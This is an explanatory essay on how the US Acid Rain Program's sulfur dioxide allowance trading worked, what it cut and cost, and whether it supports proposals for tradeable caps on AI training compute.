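# The US Acid Rain Program as a precedent for tradeable quotas on AI training compute

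## What was the Acid Rain Program, and why is it raised for AI training?

The Acid Rain Program is the United States' cap-and-trade system for sulfur dioxide, a gas that power plants release when they burn coal containing sulfur. Congress created it in Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and it took effect in 1995 under the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A cap-and-trade system fixes the total amount of an activity, divides that total into permits, and lets holders buy and sell them. The program's permits are called allowances, and each covers one ton of sulfur dioxide.

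The EPA's overview page, *Acid Rain Program*, describes the programme as the first national cap-and-trade programme in the United States. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) traces a series of later policies to it, most prominently the European Union's carbon market. The market in sulfur allowances later collapsed after court decisions and new regulations. The programme's reputation rests on the years before that, when power plants complied almost without exception and at less cost than forecasters had expected. In 2026 several writers on AI policy proposed a similar cap on computing power, with permits that companies could trade. How far the sulfur programme supports these proposals depends on how it worked and why.

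### Acid rain and the rules before 1990

Burning fossil fuels releases sulfur dioxide, which reacts in the atmosphere to form sulfuric acid, and nitrogen oxides, which form nitric acid in a similar way. The acids come down in rain, snow or dry particles. By the late 1980s, concern was growing that they were damaging forests, lakes and streams. Coal-fired power plants were the main American source of sulfur dioxide.

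Earlier pollution rules had helped cause acid rain. In the 1970s the federal government set standards for the concentration of sulfur dioxide in local air. To meet them, utilities built more than 400 tall stacks, many over 500 feet high, that spread the gas more thinly. The air near the plants improved, but the gas travelled tens or hundreds of miles and fell as acid elsewhere. Schmalensee and Stavins call acid rain largely a consequence of compliance with the local standards. Those standards limited concentrations near the plants but not the total tonnage emitted, which was what mattered for lakes several states away.

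Nearly all pollution regulation at the time was what economists call command-and-control. A regulator sets an emission rate for a whole class of plants, or specifies the equipment each plant must install, and no plant can pay another to cut emissions in its place. The required equipment was usually a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas. Such rules impose the same requirement on plants whose costs of cutting emissions differ with their age, fuel and technology. They also do not cap total emissions, since a plant that stays within its permitted rate can emit more by burning more coal, and each new plant adds its own emissions.

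Title IV fixed the national tonnage of sulfur dioxide emissions and let plant owners decide where and how to cut. An owner could install a scrubber, switch to coal with less sulfur, run the plant for fewer hours, or buy allowances from someone who had cut more than the law required. *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading* (Stavins 2005) points out that plants could either scrub or switch coal because the programme counted the tons emitted from the stack rather than the sulfur in the fuel. In 1990 this was a novel way to regulate, and some people were hostile to the idea of trading "rights to pollute".

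### Gains from trade: two plants

Suppose a regulator requires two power plants to each cut their sulfur dioxide emissions by 10,000 tons a year. Plant A can buy low-sulfur coal from a nearby mine, so each ton it cuts costs $100. Plant B has no such mine nearby and needs a scrubber, at $500 a ton. Economists call these figures abatement costs, meaning what a source spends to cut one more unit of pollution. If each plant makes its own cuts, A spends $1 million and B spends $5 million, for a total of $6 million. If A makes all 20,000 tons of cuts, the total is $2 million and emissions fall by the same amount.

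A's owner has no reason to make the extra cuts for free, but it can be paid for them by selling allowances. B buys 10,000 allowances from A and goes on emitting the 10,000 tons it would otherwise have had to cut. A cuts an extra 10,000 tons, because it no longer holds the allowances to emit them. If an allowance sells for *p* dollars, A gains 10,000 × (*p* − 100) dollars and B gains 10,000 × (500 − *p*) dollars, which add up to $4 million whatever *p* is.

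| | Equal cuts, no trade | Trade at $150 | Trade at $300 | Trade at $450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A's net cost | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.0 million profit | $2.5 million profit |
| Plant B's net cost | $5.0 million | $1.5 million | $3.0 million | $4.5 million |
| Both plants together | $6.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |

Any price between $100 and $500 leaves both owners better off than equal cuts would. Below $100, A would refuse to sell, and above $500, B would rather build the scrubber. Within that range, the price only determines how they split the saving. The regulator doesn't need to know either plant's costs. This is a large advantage, because the owners know those costs far better and have an incentive to exaggerate them.

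The example assumes that A's cost stays at $100 a ton however much it cuts. Real plants use their cheapest options first, so each further ton tends to cost more, and trade stops when the next ton would cost both plants the same. The saving also depends on the plants having different costs. If both paid $300 a ton, ordering equal cuts would be as cheap as any trade. Stavins therefore expects permit trading to work best where abatement costs differ widely, as they did for sulfur dioxide, because generating equipment varied in age and some plants were much closer than others to low-sulfur coal.

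The initial distribution of allowances has little effect on who cuts emissions. If A received 5,000 fewer allowances and B received 5,000 more, A would still make all 20,000 tons of cuts, because cutting emissions would still cost less at A. A would have fewer allowances to sell, and B would need to buy fewer. Economists have shown that this holds generally, as long as trades are not too costly to arrange. Congress could therefore use free allowances to win political support without loosening the cap.

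### The rules in order

Title IV set a goal of cutting annual sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The text of the law, in EPA's *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control* (2015), divides the reductions into two phases.

Phase I ran from 1995 to 1999 and applied to the dirtiest part of the industry, 263 generating units at 110 plants, which belonged to 61 utilities in 21 eastern and midwestern states. A unit is a single boiler with the generator it drives, and one plant may have several. The US Energy Information Administration's *The Effects of Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments* (1997) counts 261 units in the statute's list. Another 182 units joined as substitution or compensating units, which brought the Phase I total from 263 to 445. Under the substitution rule, an owner could move a listed unit's obligation to another unit under the same control, provided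 the total cut was at least as large.

Phase II began in 2000 and covered nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the continental United States. Schmalensee and Stavins put the number of units at about 3,200, while EPA puts it at over 2,000. Existing units that served only generators of 25 megawatts or less were exempt.

Most accounts give the Phase II cap as 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants emitted in 1980. Under the statute, that total consists of 8.90 million tons of basic allowances and 50,000 more for Phase I units in ten named states. Congress also authorised up to 530,000 bonus allowances a year from 2000 to 2009, so the yearly issue could reach 9.48 million tons until 2010, when the cap took its final form.

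**Free allocation.** Existing plants received almost all the allowances without charge, in proportion to the fuel they had burned in the past. For Phase I, Congress wrote a tonnage for each unit into a table in the statute, from 760 allowances a year for a small unit at the Miami Fort plant in Ohio to 94,840 for one at the Cumberland plant in Tennessee. For Phase II it laid down formulas. The main one applied to units of at least 75 megawatts whose emission rate in 1985 had been 1.20 pounds of sulfur dioxide or more per million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat):

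allowances per year = baseline × 1.20 ÷ 2,000

A unit's baseline is the heat content, in millions of Btu, of the fuel it burned in an average year between 1985 and 1987. Multiplying the baseline by 1.20 gives pounds of sulfur dioxide, and dividing by 2,000 converts the pounds to tons. A large unit that burned 50 trillion Btu of fuel a year has a baseline of 50 million, so it receives 50,000,000 × 1.20 ÷ 2,000 = 30,000 allowances. If its coal gives off 4 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu, the unit has been emitting 100,000 tons a year and now has free allowances for less than a third of that.

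Coal units already cleaner than 1.20 pounds came under other formulas. For example, a unit with a rate between 0.60 and 1.20 pounds received its baseline times its 1985 rate (or its legal limit, if lower) plus 20 percent, which left it some room to grow. Together, the formulas could easily have allocated more than 8.90 million tons, so the statute required EPA to cut every unit's basic allocation proportionally until the total fit, which made that total a cap.

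The main Phase II formula for allocating allowances combined grandfathering and benchmarking, two methods that economists usually treat as distinct. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), which proposes a similar system for AI, describes both. Under grandfathering, each company's allowances are a fixed fraction of its own past emissions, so the biggest polluters get the most. Under benchmarking, a company's allowances equal its current output times a standard emissions rate, which favors cleaner producers. The Phase II formula multiplied a standard rate by past fuel use. Two units that had burned the same amount of fuel therefore got the same number of allowances, even if one had emitted three times as much, and neither could get more allowances by burning more coal later. Stavins observes that simple formulas based on historical data have proved hard to contest or manipulate.

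EPA held back about 2.8 percent of the allowances each year and sold them at auction. It sold 150,000 a year in Phase I, out of 5.7 million, and 250,000 a year in Phase II. According to EPA's *Frequent Questions about the Acid Rain Program Allowance Auction*, half of the allowances auctioned each year in Phase II could be used in the year of sale and the other half only from seven years later. EPA filled the highest bids first and could not set a minimum price for the allowances it had held back. It passed the proceeds to the generating units whose allowances it had withheld, so the government earned nothing. The auction gave the market a visible price. It also gave newcomers a source of allowances, since most new generating units got none for free and had to buy all they needed.

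EPA kept a registry of who held which allowances and published the data. Anyone could own allowances, and a few local environmental groups bought some to retire them. Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, a transfer took effect only once EPA had received and recorded a certificate signed by both parties, but the agency did not have to approve the deal beforehand. Stavins thinks this is important because the need for approval of individual trades had hampered an EPA trading scheme for local air pollutants in the 1970s. Private brokers soon began matching buyers with sellers and publishing prices.

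Owners could save spare allowances for any later year, a practice known as banking, and allowances from Phase I remained valid in Phase II. Borrowing, or using an allowance before the year it was issued for, was illegal. The cap limited how many allowances EPA issued for each year, so emissions in a given year could exceed it if plants used saved allowances. Total emissions over the life of the programme still could not exceed the total allowances issued. Banking also gave owners a reason to make cheap cuts early.

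At the end of each year, every source had to hold an allowance for each ton of emissions its smokestack instruments had recorded. EPA deducted those allowances, and a source that had too few owed a fine. Sources did not have to match their emissions with allowances hour by hour during the year.

For the unit with 30,000 allowances, the auction reserve takes 840 and leaves 29,160. If the owner switches to coal that emits 2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu and burns as much as before, emissions fall to 50,000 tons and the owner must obtain another 20,840 allowances. If the owner keeps the old coal and installs a scrubber that removes 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, emissions fall to 10,000 tons and the owner has 19,160 allowances to sell or save. The better option depends on the prices of coal, scrubbers and allowances, and the statute left the choice to the owner.

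### Compute and quotas

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits the training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for decimals. Bornstein and Bedi, relying on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ FLOP.

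A law that measures training compute has to define which compute counts toward a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including work that wasn't strictly necessary, because a narrower count could create loopholes.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A compute quota is a legal limit on the compute a developer may use for training or research in a given period, and it is tradeable if the developer can sell any part it does not use. A compute threshold, by contrast, is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. It does not limit total compute, so a developer that meets those duties can train as many models above the threshold as it likes. California's SB 1047,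 a bill the governor vetoed, used a threshold to define the frontier models it covered. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* rates thresholds among the best tools for identifying models that may be high-risk and deserve further scrutiny.

### Why limit compute, and what the sulfur programme offers

Most of the people who want a limit on the total are worried about catastrophe. *Keep the Future Human*, an online essay, argues that a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, and a limit on its rate, could probably prevent runaway superintelligence. It reasons that rivals will hold back only if they can check on one another, and that nobody knows how to verify the capabilities of complex software worldwide, whereas hardware is much easier to control. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute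 from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. It also warns that attempts at restraint can do more harm than good, both for safety and for other things people care about.

A limit could cover more than training runs. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for research and development. The cap is meant to slow algorithmic progress, the improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same capability with less compute. If a slowdown becomes necessary, the essay considers such a cap less harmful than taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres or a six-month pause in training.

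Bornstein and Bedi have other reasons. They object that the industry's habit of scaling up shuts out universities and smaller companies and drives up electricity use, and they want a market that rewards efficiency. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had to work around American restrictions on chip exports and found ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. A cap that prompted similar efficiency gains would make AI cheaper and cleaner, but it would be less effective at limiting capabilities, because developers could do more with the same compute.

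A government could pursue these aims without trading, by forbidding training above a certain size. Cap-and-trade is proposed as a way to decide who gets to use the compute that remains. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) gives the fullest list of borrowed features. Compute can be counted, because data centres already meter and bill for it, which Christoph likens to measuring emissions at the smokestack. A regulator sets the total for a period and doesn't need a separate limit for each company. Companies then trade, so that scarce compute goes to whoever values it most and the industry finds the cheapest way to comply. Audits and rising penalties make compliance cheaper than evasion.

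In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, Semafor reported. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the scenario also has countries cap the production of compute and robots and sell tradeable permits to build them. This cap applies to building hardware, whereas Christoph's applies to large training runs.

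Both proposals differ from the Acid Rain Program in how they handle money. Congress gave away all but a few of the sulfur allowances, auctioned the rest, and returned the proceeds to the plants. Christoph would auction permits and spend the revenue on audits and on AI infrastructure in poorer countries, while *Plan A* would pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

Christoph's argument uses the European carbon market as its model and does not mention the sulfur programme by name. The sulfur programme is arguably the better comparison, because it could concentrate on what Stavins counts as a few hundred power plants, while carbon dioxide comes from a vast number of very different sources. Frontier training is more concentrated still. The European market also started badly, with too many permits and a crash in their price. Christoph acknowledges that history and adds two cautions about the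 analogy: "Compute is not harm", and developers might split up their training runs to stay below the permit threshold.

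## How much did it cut, what did it cost, and was trading the reason?

Sulfur dioxide emissions from American power plants fell 36 percent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal-fired plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Schmalensee and Stavins report that emissions reached the long-term target of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million by 2010. EPA's *2022 Progress Report At A Glance* puts the 2022 total at 852,000 tons, 93 percent below the 1995 level.

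The cost is harder to judge. Supporters of the programme say that it cost less than forecast and less than command-and-control regulation would have. These claims need different evidence. A forecast can turn out too high because coal became cheaper, which might have happened under any kind of regulation. Measuring what trading saved means estimating what the same cut would have cost without it, and that estimate depends on which rules one assumes Congress would have passed instead.

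### The fall in emissions

Emissions would have changed after 1990 even without the programme, so comparing two years doesn't show how much of the cut it caused. In *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits*, Ellerman (2003) multiplied the fuel each unit burned in a given year by the unit's emission rate from shortly before the programme began. This estimates what the unit would have emitted with its old coal and equipment, and the cut is that estimate minus its actual emissions. By this method, the programme cut emissions by 3.9 million tons in 1995, its first year, and by 6.3 million in 2001. These figures are too high to the extent that cheaper clean coal or other regulations would have lowered emission rates after 1995 anyway.

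The cuts came early because owners could bank allowances. By 2001 plants had cut emissions by 33.7 million tons in total, compared with the 26.1 million tons the rules would have required by then without banking. When Phase II began in 2000, the allowances issued each year to units already in the programme fell by about half, from the equivalent of 1.85 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu to 0.87, but their average emission rate fell by only 10 percent. These units had saved 1.8 million allowances in 1999, and in 2000 they drew 1.5 million from the accumulated stock.

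The substitution and compensating units that owners volunteered for Phase I weakened the cap, because each brought its own allocation of allowances. Owners gained most by volunteering units that would have emitted less than their allocation anyway, since they could sell the surplus allowances or use them elsewhere. Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues found in *Markets for Clean Air* (2000), a book on the programme's first three years, that owners did volunteer such units. According to *A Review of Markets for Clean Air* (Cramton, 2000), the volunteered units appear to have raised emissions by one to two million tons.

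Much of the fall in emissions after the mid-2000s had causes other than the Acid Rain Program. In December 2003 EPA issued a draft of the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to cut sulfur dioxide in the eastern states far below the Title IV cap. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, treat compliance decisions after 2003 as responses to a different set of rules. EPA's *Programs & Progress* dates the interstate rule to 2009–2014 and its successor, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, to 2015 onwards. Standards for mercury and other toxic emissions added to the pressure on coal plants. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2022) credits all these rules, together with trends in the power industry, for the fall in emissions to 936,000 tons by 2021. The most important trend was the switch from coal to natural gas, which emits almost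 no sulfur dioxide when burned. The drop to about 10 million tons in the early 2000s is therefore a better measure of what the Acid Rain Program achieved than the 93 percent reduction in EPA's latest figures.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) collected several of the early cost forecasts in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*. The table lists them beside later figures, with cost estimates in 1995 dollars.

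| Forecaster | Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1983 | Yearly cost of a bill to require scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants | $7.9 billion | The bill did not become law |
| Temple, Barker and Sloane, 1983 | Yearly cost of the same bill | $11.5 billion | The bill did not become law |
| EPA, 1989 | Yearly cost of the full programme, with trading | $2.7–6.2 billion | $1.0–1.4 billion |
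| EPA, 1990 | Yearly cost of the full programme, with trading | $2.3–5.9 billion | $1.0–1.4 billion |
| EPA, 1990 | Cost of cutting the last ton, which should match the long-run allowance price | $579–760 | $291 (projection for 2010) |
| Electricity industry, 1990 | Allowance price | $1,500 | $150–200 (market price around 2002) |

The later figure for total cost is itself a projection for 2010, which Carlson and colleagues put at $1.04 billion and Ellerman and colleagues at $1.4 billion. Nobody can check these numbers, because newer rules overtook the programme before it reached the steady state both groups had in mind. For a few earlier years, there are estimates based on what plants actually did. For 1995, when the programme covered only the dirtiest plants and those that volunteered, Ellerman and colleagues put the cost at $726 million and Carlson and colleagues at $832 million. Ellerman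 considers $750 million a year a good approximation for the start of Phase I.

Allowance prices made the larger impression at the time. Most forecasters had expected allowances to sell for $250 to $400 a ton in the first years of Phase I and $500 to $1,000 in Phase II. The price fell to $65 in early 1996 and peaked only slightly above $200 through 2002. Regulatory changes then sent it above $1,200 and later almost to zero. In March 1997 Carol Browner, the head of EPA, said that industry had once projected $1,500 and that allowances were selling for less than $100. Janet Yellen, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, made a similar comparison before Congress a year later.

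Carlson and colleagues consider this argument misleading. A low allowance price shows that the next ton is cheap to cut, whether or not the market made it so. The price can also be low even if many companies that would gain from trading don't trade. The high forecasts were also mostly for Phase II, when the cap would be tighter, so a fair comparison with a 1997 price would have to discount them.

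The allowance price was a poor guide even to what plants were spending. Cutting 3.9 million tons in 1995 cost $726 million, or about $186 a ton, yet by the end of that year allowances cost $100 or less. Power companies had planned for higher prices. Some had built scrubbers or signed long contracts for low-sulfur coal, so they cut more than they needed to and had allowances to spare. *Markets for Clean Air* explains the early fall in the price largely in this way. *An interim evaluation of sulfur dioxide emissions trading* (1998) likewise concludes that companies invested too much because they had misjudged the market, and that allowance prices substantially understated the cost of cutting emissions.

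The gap between forecast and outcome for Phase I nearly disappears when measured by cost per ton. Ellerman and colleagues compared the 1995 figure with forecasts from a few years earlier. The actual cost was 3 to 15 percent higher than forecasts that assumed companies would make full use of trading, and 20 to 35 percent lower than forecasts that assumed little trading. The economists who had expected an active market were roughly right about the cost per ton, but many early estimates understated how much of the required cut would happen without the programme.

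### Railroads and western coal

Emissions at the units that the programme would later cover were already falling between 1985 and 1993, mainly because low-sulfur western coal had become cheaper for power plants to use. Coal from the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana is the cheapest to mine in the United States and has the least sulfur, but most coal-fired plants are far away, along or east of the Mississippi River. A federal commission set railroad freight rates until laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let the railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts with their customers. The average rate for hauling Powder River coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Power companies also found inexpensive ways to adapt boilers designed for eastern coal.

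In some places, cleaner coal had become cheaper than high-sulfur coal. Chan and colleagues estimated delivered prices for each region around 2002. In the Midwest, Powder River coal cost an average of 97 cents per million Btu, compared with 116 cents for high-sulfur coal from northern Appalachia. In the Northeast, Powder River coal cost 135 cents and the Appalachian coal 112 cents. A Midwestern plant could therefore cut both its emissions and its fuel bill, though it first had to pay to convert its boiler. A plant in Pennsylvania usually had to pay more for cleaner fuel.

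Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emission reductions to railroad deregulation and two-thirds to the programme. The two-thirds is the effect of having a cap, with or without trading. According to Ellerman, plants were switching to western coal regardless of the cap, and this reduced the cuts needed to meet the Phase I cap by about 1.7 million tons. That was about half of the cuts early estimates had said the cap would require.

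Cheap coal also lowered the cost of the remaining cuts. Carlson and colleagues calculated that, with emissions held constant, the cost of cutting one more ton at a typical Phase I unit fell by about $250 between 1985 and 1995. Changes in fuel prices account for about $200 of this and better technology for about $50. They projected that in 2010 plants would obtain 57 percent of the reductions from fuel switching at no cost or at a profit. With 1989 prices and technology, the share would have been 21 percent.

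Their estimates for 2010 also show that trading explains little of this decline. The table gives the yearly cost of meeting the cap if every plant had to meet the same emission rate, and the cost if plants instead made every worthwhile trade.

| Assumptions | Uniform emission rate | Ideal trading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 prices and technology | $2.67 billion | $1.90 billion | $0.77 billion |
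| 1995 prices and technology | $2.23 billion | $1.51 billion | $0.72 billion |
| 1995 prices, 2010 technology | $1.82 billion | $1.04 billion | $0.78 billion |

The cost falls by about $850 million from the top row to the bottom in both columns, while the gain from trading hardly changes. Cheap coal helps explain why the programme cost less than EPA had forecast, but it would have lowered the cost of a flexible rule without trading just as much. Under a compute cap, the counterpart of cheap coal would be algorithmic progress.

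Most plants complied by changing their coal. Of the 263 units required to take part in Phase I, 52 percent mainly switched to low-sulfur coal or blended it with their usual supply, and they produced 59 percent of the reductions. About 10 percent of the units installed scrubbers and produced 28 percent of the reductions. Another 32 percent combined some switching with extra allowances and produced 9 percent. Schmalensee and Stavins take these figures from the Energy Information Administration. Cramton gives scrubbers a larger share, 37 percent, based on *Markets for Clean Air*, probably because the book doesn't count switching that would have happened anyway because coal was cheap.

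### What the same cut would have cost without trading

Economists usually express the saving from trading as a share of what the alternative would have cost:

saving = (cost without trading − cost with trading) ÷ cost without trading

No one has observed what the cuts would have cost without trading, so researchers have to choose a rule that would have cut emissions by a similar amount and estimate how each plant would have responded. Some studies use a scrubber mandate, and others use a uniform emission rate, which leaves each plant free to choose its coal and equipment. A third possibility is to limit each unit's emissions to its own allowances, without letting it sell them, save them or use anyone else's.

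**Potential savings.** Carlson and colleagues used data from 1985 to 1994 on 734 generating units without scrubbers to estimate how each unit's costs rise as it cuts more. They then calculated the cheapest way to spread the cuts across all units and compared its cost with that of other rules. They estimated that trading could save $784 million (43 percent) in 2010 compared with a uniform emission rate, and almost $1.6 billion (about 60 percent) compared with compulsory scrubbers. For Phase I, the potential saving compared with a uniform rate was only $250 million a year. Phase II offered more because it brought in units with very different costs. In 1994, the average cost of cutting another ton was $121 at Phase I units and $1,092 at Phase II units.

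These figures hold only if the market works perfectly. Carlson and colleagues estimated that plants actually spent $280 million more than the cheapest solution in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996. This excess was larger than the whole potential gain from trading, so on this evidence trading saved nothing in its first two years. The researchers weren't surprised, because utilities had little experience with this kind of regulation, and they expected the savings to come later.

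Ellerman and colleagues estimated that the program saved about $350 million a year in its first years. They added up what plants had spent on scrubbers and on the price premium for low-sulfur coal, and compared the total with the cost of a fixed limit for each unit. Over 13 years, they estimated that trading cut the bill from $36 billion to $16 billion, or by about 55 percent. Cramton calls the fixed limits "a bit of a straw man", though he accepts that comparing against them captures the gains from flexibility. The $20 billion saving also includes gains from banking allowances for later use, but these account for only $1.4 billion.

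Ellerman, who led the work on the book, later compared the two studies. He says both assumed the same alternative for 1995 and 1996, so that choice cannot explain why they disagree. Some of the gap in estimated costs comes from scrubbers. Carlson and colleagues used figures from before 1995 to estimate that the scrubbers cost $274 million a year to run, but they performed much better than expected and cost about $89 million. However, correcting this would lower the cost of the alternative by the same amount, and Ellerman concedes that the finding of no savings would still hold.

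There is still disagreement about whether power companies chose the cheapest options. Ellerman and colleagues assumed that they nearly did. This is supported by the fact that by the middle of 1994 all allowances were selling at about the same price at any one time, and that few units were emitting at the rate they would have had to meet without trading. But companies also had reasons to choose more expensive options. To protect miners of high-sulfur coal, some state regulators agreed in advance that utilities could recover the cost of scrubbers from customers, but left it unclear whether they could recover the cost of other methods. Congress also set aside 3.5 million bonus allowances for plants that installed scrubbers, to help the same miners. Companies also made limited use of the outside market. Cramton reports that utilities covered about three-quarters of their units' shortfalls by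 moving allowances between units they already owned, and that only one utility relied heavily on buying from others.

In *What Did the Market Buy?*, Keohane (2003) used observed decisions to model whether each unit would install a scrubber. He then simulated those decisions under a uniform emission rate that would have produced the same total reduction. In the simulation, units installed about a third more scrubbers, including more at plants where scrubbing was expensive. The uniform rate would have cost $150 million to $270 million more a year, so trading saved 16 to 25 percent.

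Chan and colleagues carried out a similar exercise for 2002, the third year of Phase II, with 761 coal-fired units. Their model gives each unit 72 options, made up of 36 ways of buying coal, each with or without a scrubber. Compared with a uniform rate that would have produced the same emissions, trading saved about $200 million, or roughly 20 percent of what the units spent. (As a share of the cost without trading, which is the usual measure, this is nearer 17 percent.)

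Chan and colleagues' estimate of $200 million is far below the $784 million that Carlson and colleagues had projected, for two reasons. First, the units were still using banked and purchased allowances in 2002 and emitted 40 percent more than their own allocation for the year, so a uniform rule that allowed the same emissions would have been fairly lax and cheap to meet. Second, some companies passed up the cheapest option. Between 1996 and 2002, 14 units installed scrubbers that removed sulfur dioxide for $247 to $1,702 a ton, when an allowance cost about $160. This added $88 million to costs in 2002. Chan and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, partly because a study of a single year misses the benefits of banking.

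Hancevic (2015), in *Scrubbing vs. Fuel Switching*, shows how much the estimated saving depends on the policy the programme is compared with. He modelled 736 units from 1995 to 2005, allowing for owners planning ahead for changes in coal and allowance prices. In the same model, for the same units and years, the programme saved $4.7 billion compared with a uniform emission rate and $14.8 billion compared with compulsory scrubbers.

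| Study | Period | Alternative to trading | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues | 1995–1996, actual | Uniform emission rate | None |
| Carlson and colleagues | 2010, potential | Uniform emission rate | $784 million a year (43%) |
| Carlson and colleagues | 2010, potential | Compulsory scrubbers | Almost $1.6 billion a year (about 60%) |
| Ellerman and colleagues | 13 years | Fixed limit for each unit | $20 billion in total (55%) |
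| Keohane | Phase I | Uniform emission rate | $150–270 million a year (16–25%) |
| Chan and colleagues | 2002 | Uniform emission rate | $200 million a year (about 20%) |
| Hancevic | 1995–2005 | Uniform emission rate | $4.7 billion in total |
| Hancevic | 1995–2005 | Compulsory scrubbers | $14.8 billion in total |

Schmalensee and Stavins summarise the literature as showing savings of at least 15 percent and perhaps as much as 90 percent. Estimates are higher when the alternative to trading is rigid, when the cap is strict, or when the study assumes that companies made every worthwhile trade. None of the estimates in the table exceeds about 60 percent, and the result for 1995 and 1996 is below 15 percent. The studies that best isolate the effect of trading start from what plants did and compare it with a rule that still let them choose their coal. They suggest a saving of about a fifth once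 the market had had time to develop.

### Would Congress have required scrubbers?

A fifth may be too low if the realistic alternative was a scrubber mandate. Schmalensee and Stavins accept that western coal would have made a conventional programme cheaper too, but point out that a rule requiring scrubbers at every plant might have stopped companies from taking advantage of that coal. A plant that has to run a scrubber gains much less from paying extra for low-sulphur coal. Stavins (Choices, 2005) counts avoiding such a requirement among the trading system's most significant benefits.

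There was a real chance that Congress would mandate scrubbers. Since 1978 federal rules had in effect required them at new coal plants, again partly to protect mining jobs, and some of the more than 70 acid rain bills introduced in the 1980s would have extended the requirement to existing plants. But other bills proposed a uniform emission rate instead, and Title IV itself uses emission rates to control nitrogen oxides. Ellerman adds that Congress had failed for a decade to agree on any earlier proposal, and that the promise of a market helped to end the deadlock. If so, Congress may not have required any cut in 1990 without trading.

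Carlson and colleagues conclude that most of the fall in costs came from the freedom to use cheaper coal and better technology, and much less from trading. A compute quota would offer that kind of freedom even if companies couldn't sell what they didn't use, so the case for making quotas tradeable rests on the smaller gain from moving permits between companies.

### Health benefits and the location of emissions

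Around the time the law passed, some economists expected its benefits to roughly equal its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins cite later estimates that put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Even the lowest benefit estimate is almost 30 times the highest cost estimate.

Over 95 percent of this benefit comes from improvements in human health, not from healthier lakes or forests. Sulfur dioxide forms sulfate particles in the air that are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to be breathed deep into the lungs, and the evidence that such particles shorten lives grew quickly during the 1990s. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government did the right thing for the wrong reason. They call the health benefits completely unanticipated, which may go slightly too far. Ellerman recalls that research was already beginning to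 implicate fine particles in 1990, and that concern about them was a secondary motive for the law, whose stated aim was to reduce acid rain.

Progress on acid rain has been slower. EPA reports that sulfate falling in rain and snow in the eastern states dropped by 73 percent between 2000–2002 and 2020–2022, and that lakes and streams in New England and the Adirondack and Catskill mountains have regained some of their capacity to neutralise acid. Acidified ecosystems take much longer to recover than scientists had thought. Schmalensee and Stavins believe that the ecological benefits alone are probably worth less than the programme cost, although at least one study found the opposite.

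Emissions still caused large damage under the cap. Chan and colleagues estimate that the 10.2 million tons emitted in 2002 caused about 21,000 deaths and other harm to health, which they value together at $120 billion. This is nearly $12,000 a ton, when an allowance to emit a ton cost less than $200. The estimate depends heavily on their value of about $6 million per life, but it would have to be more than 50 times too high for the allowance price to reflect the harm.

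Trading also affected where the harm fell. Because the programme was national, a plant near a large city could buy allowances from one in a thinly populated area. Early studies found no serious local concentrations of pollution. The largest cuts came in the regions that had contributed most to acid rain, which Cramton attributes partly to luck. Chan and colleagues looked instead at total exposure to fine particles. They compared actual emissions in 2002 with a case that had the same total emissions, but in which every unit kept to its own allocation plus whatever it had withdrawn from its bank that year. With trading, health damage was $2.1 billion (1.8 percent) higher and there were 386 more deaths.

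Plants west of the Mississippi, close to low-sulfur coal, could cut emissions cheaply and sold allowances to plants in the more crowded East. Cutting a ton of emissions cost more in the East, and each ton emitted there did more harm, so the trades that saved the most money tended to move pollution towards more people. Estimates of the effect range from $750 million, if a lower value is placed on a life, to $3.4 billion, if the particles are more dangerous than the main estimate assumes.

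These figures don't show that trading did more harm than good, because the $2.1 billion covers every unit in the programme, while the $200 million saving covers only the 761 units in the cost model. Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting one from the other. The effect on damage, like the effect on costs, also depends on what trading is compared with. Compared with a uniform emission rate for those 761 units, trading slightly reduced the damage, by $170 million and 25 deaths. But this comparison leaves out much of the shift from west to east, because the uniform rate allows the units the same 7 million tons they actually emitted, including tons covered by allowances bought from plants elsewhere. As a remedy, Chan and colleagues suggest trading ratios, which Title IV lacked and which would require a plant in a densely populated area to use more allowances for each ton.

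## What would a tradeable compute quota look like?

Under the fullest proposal for tradeable permits in AI training, a developer needs more permits for each unit of compute the riskier its work appears. This is a version of the trading ratios that Title IV lacked.

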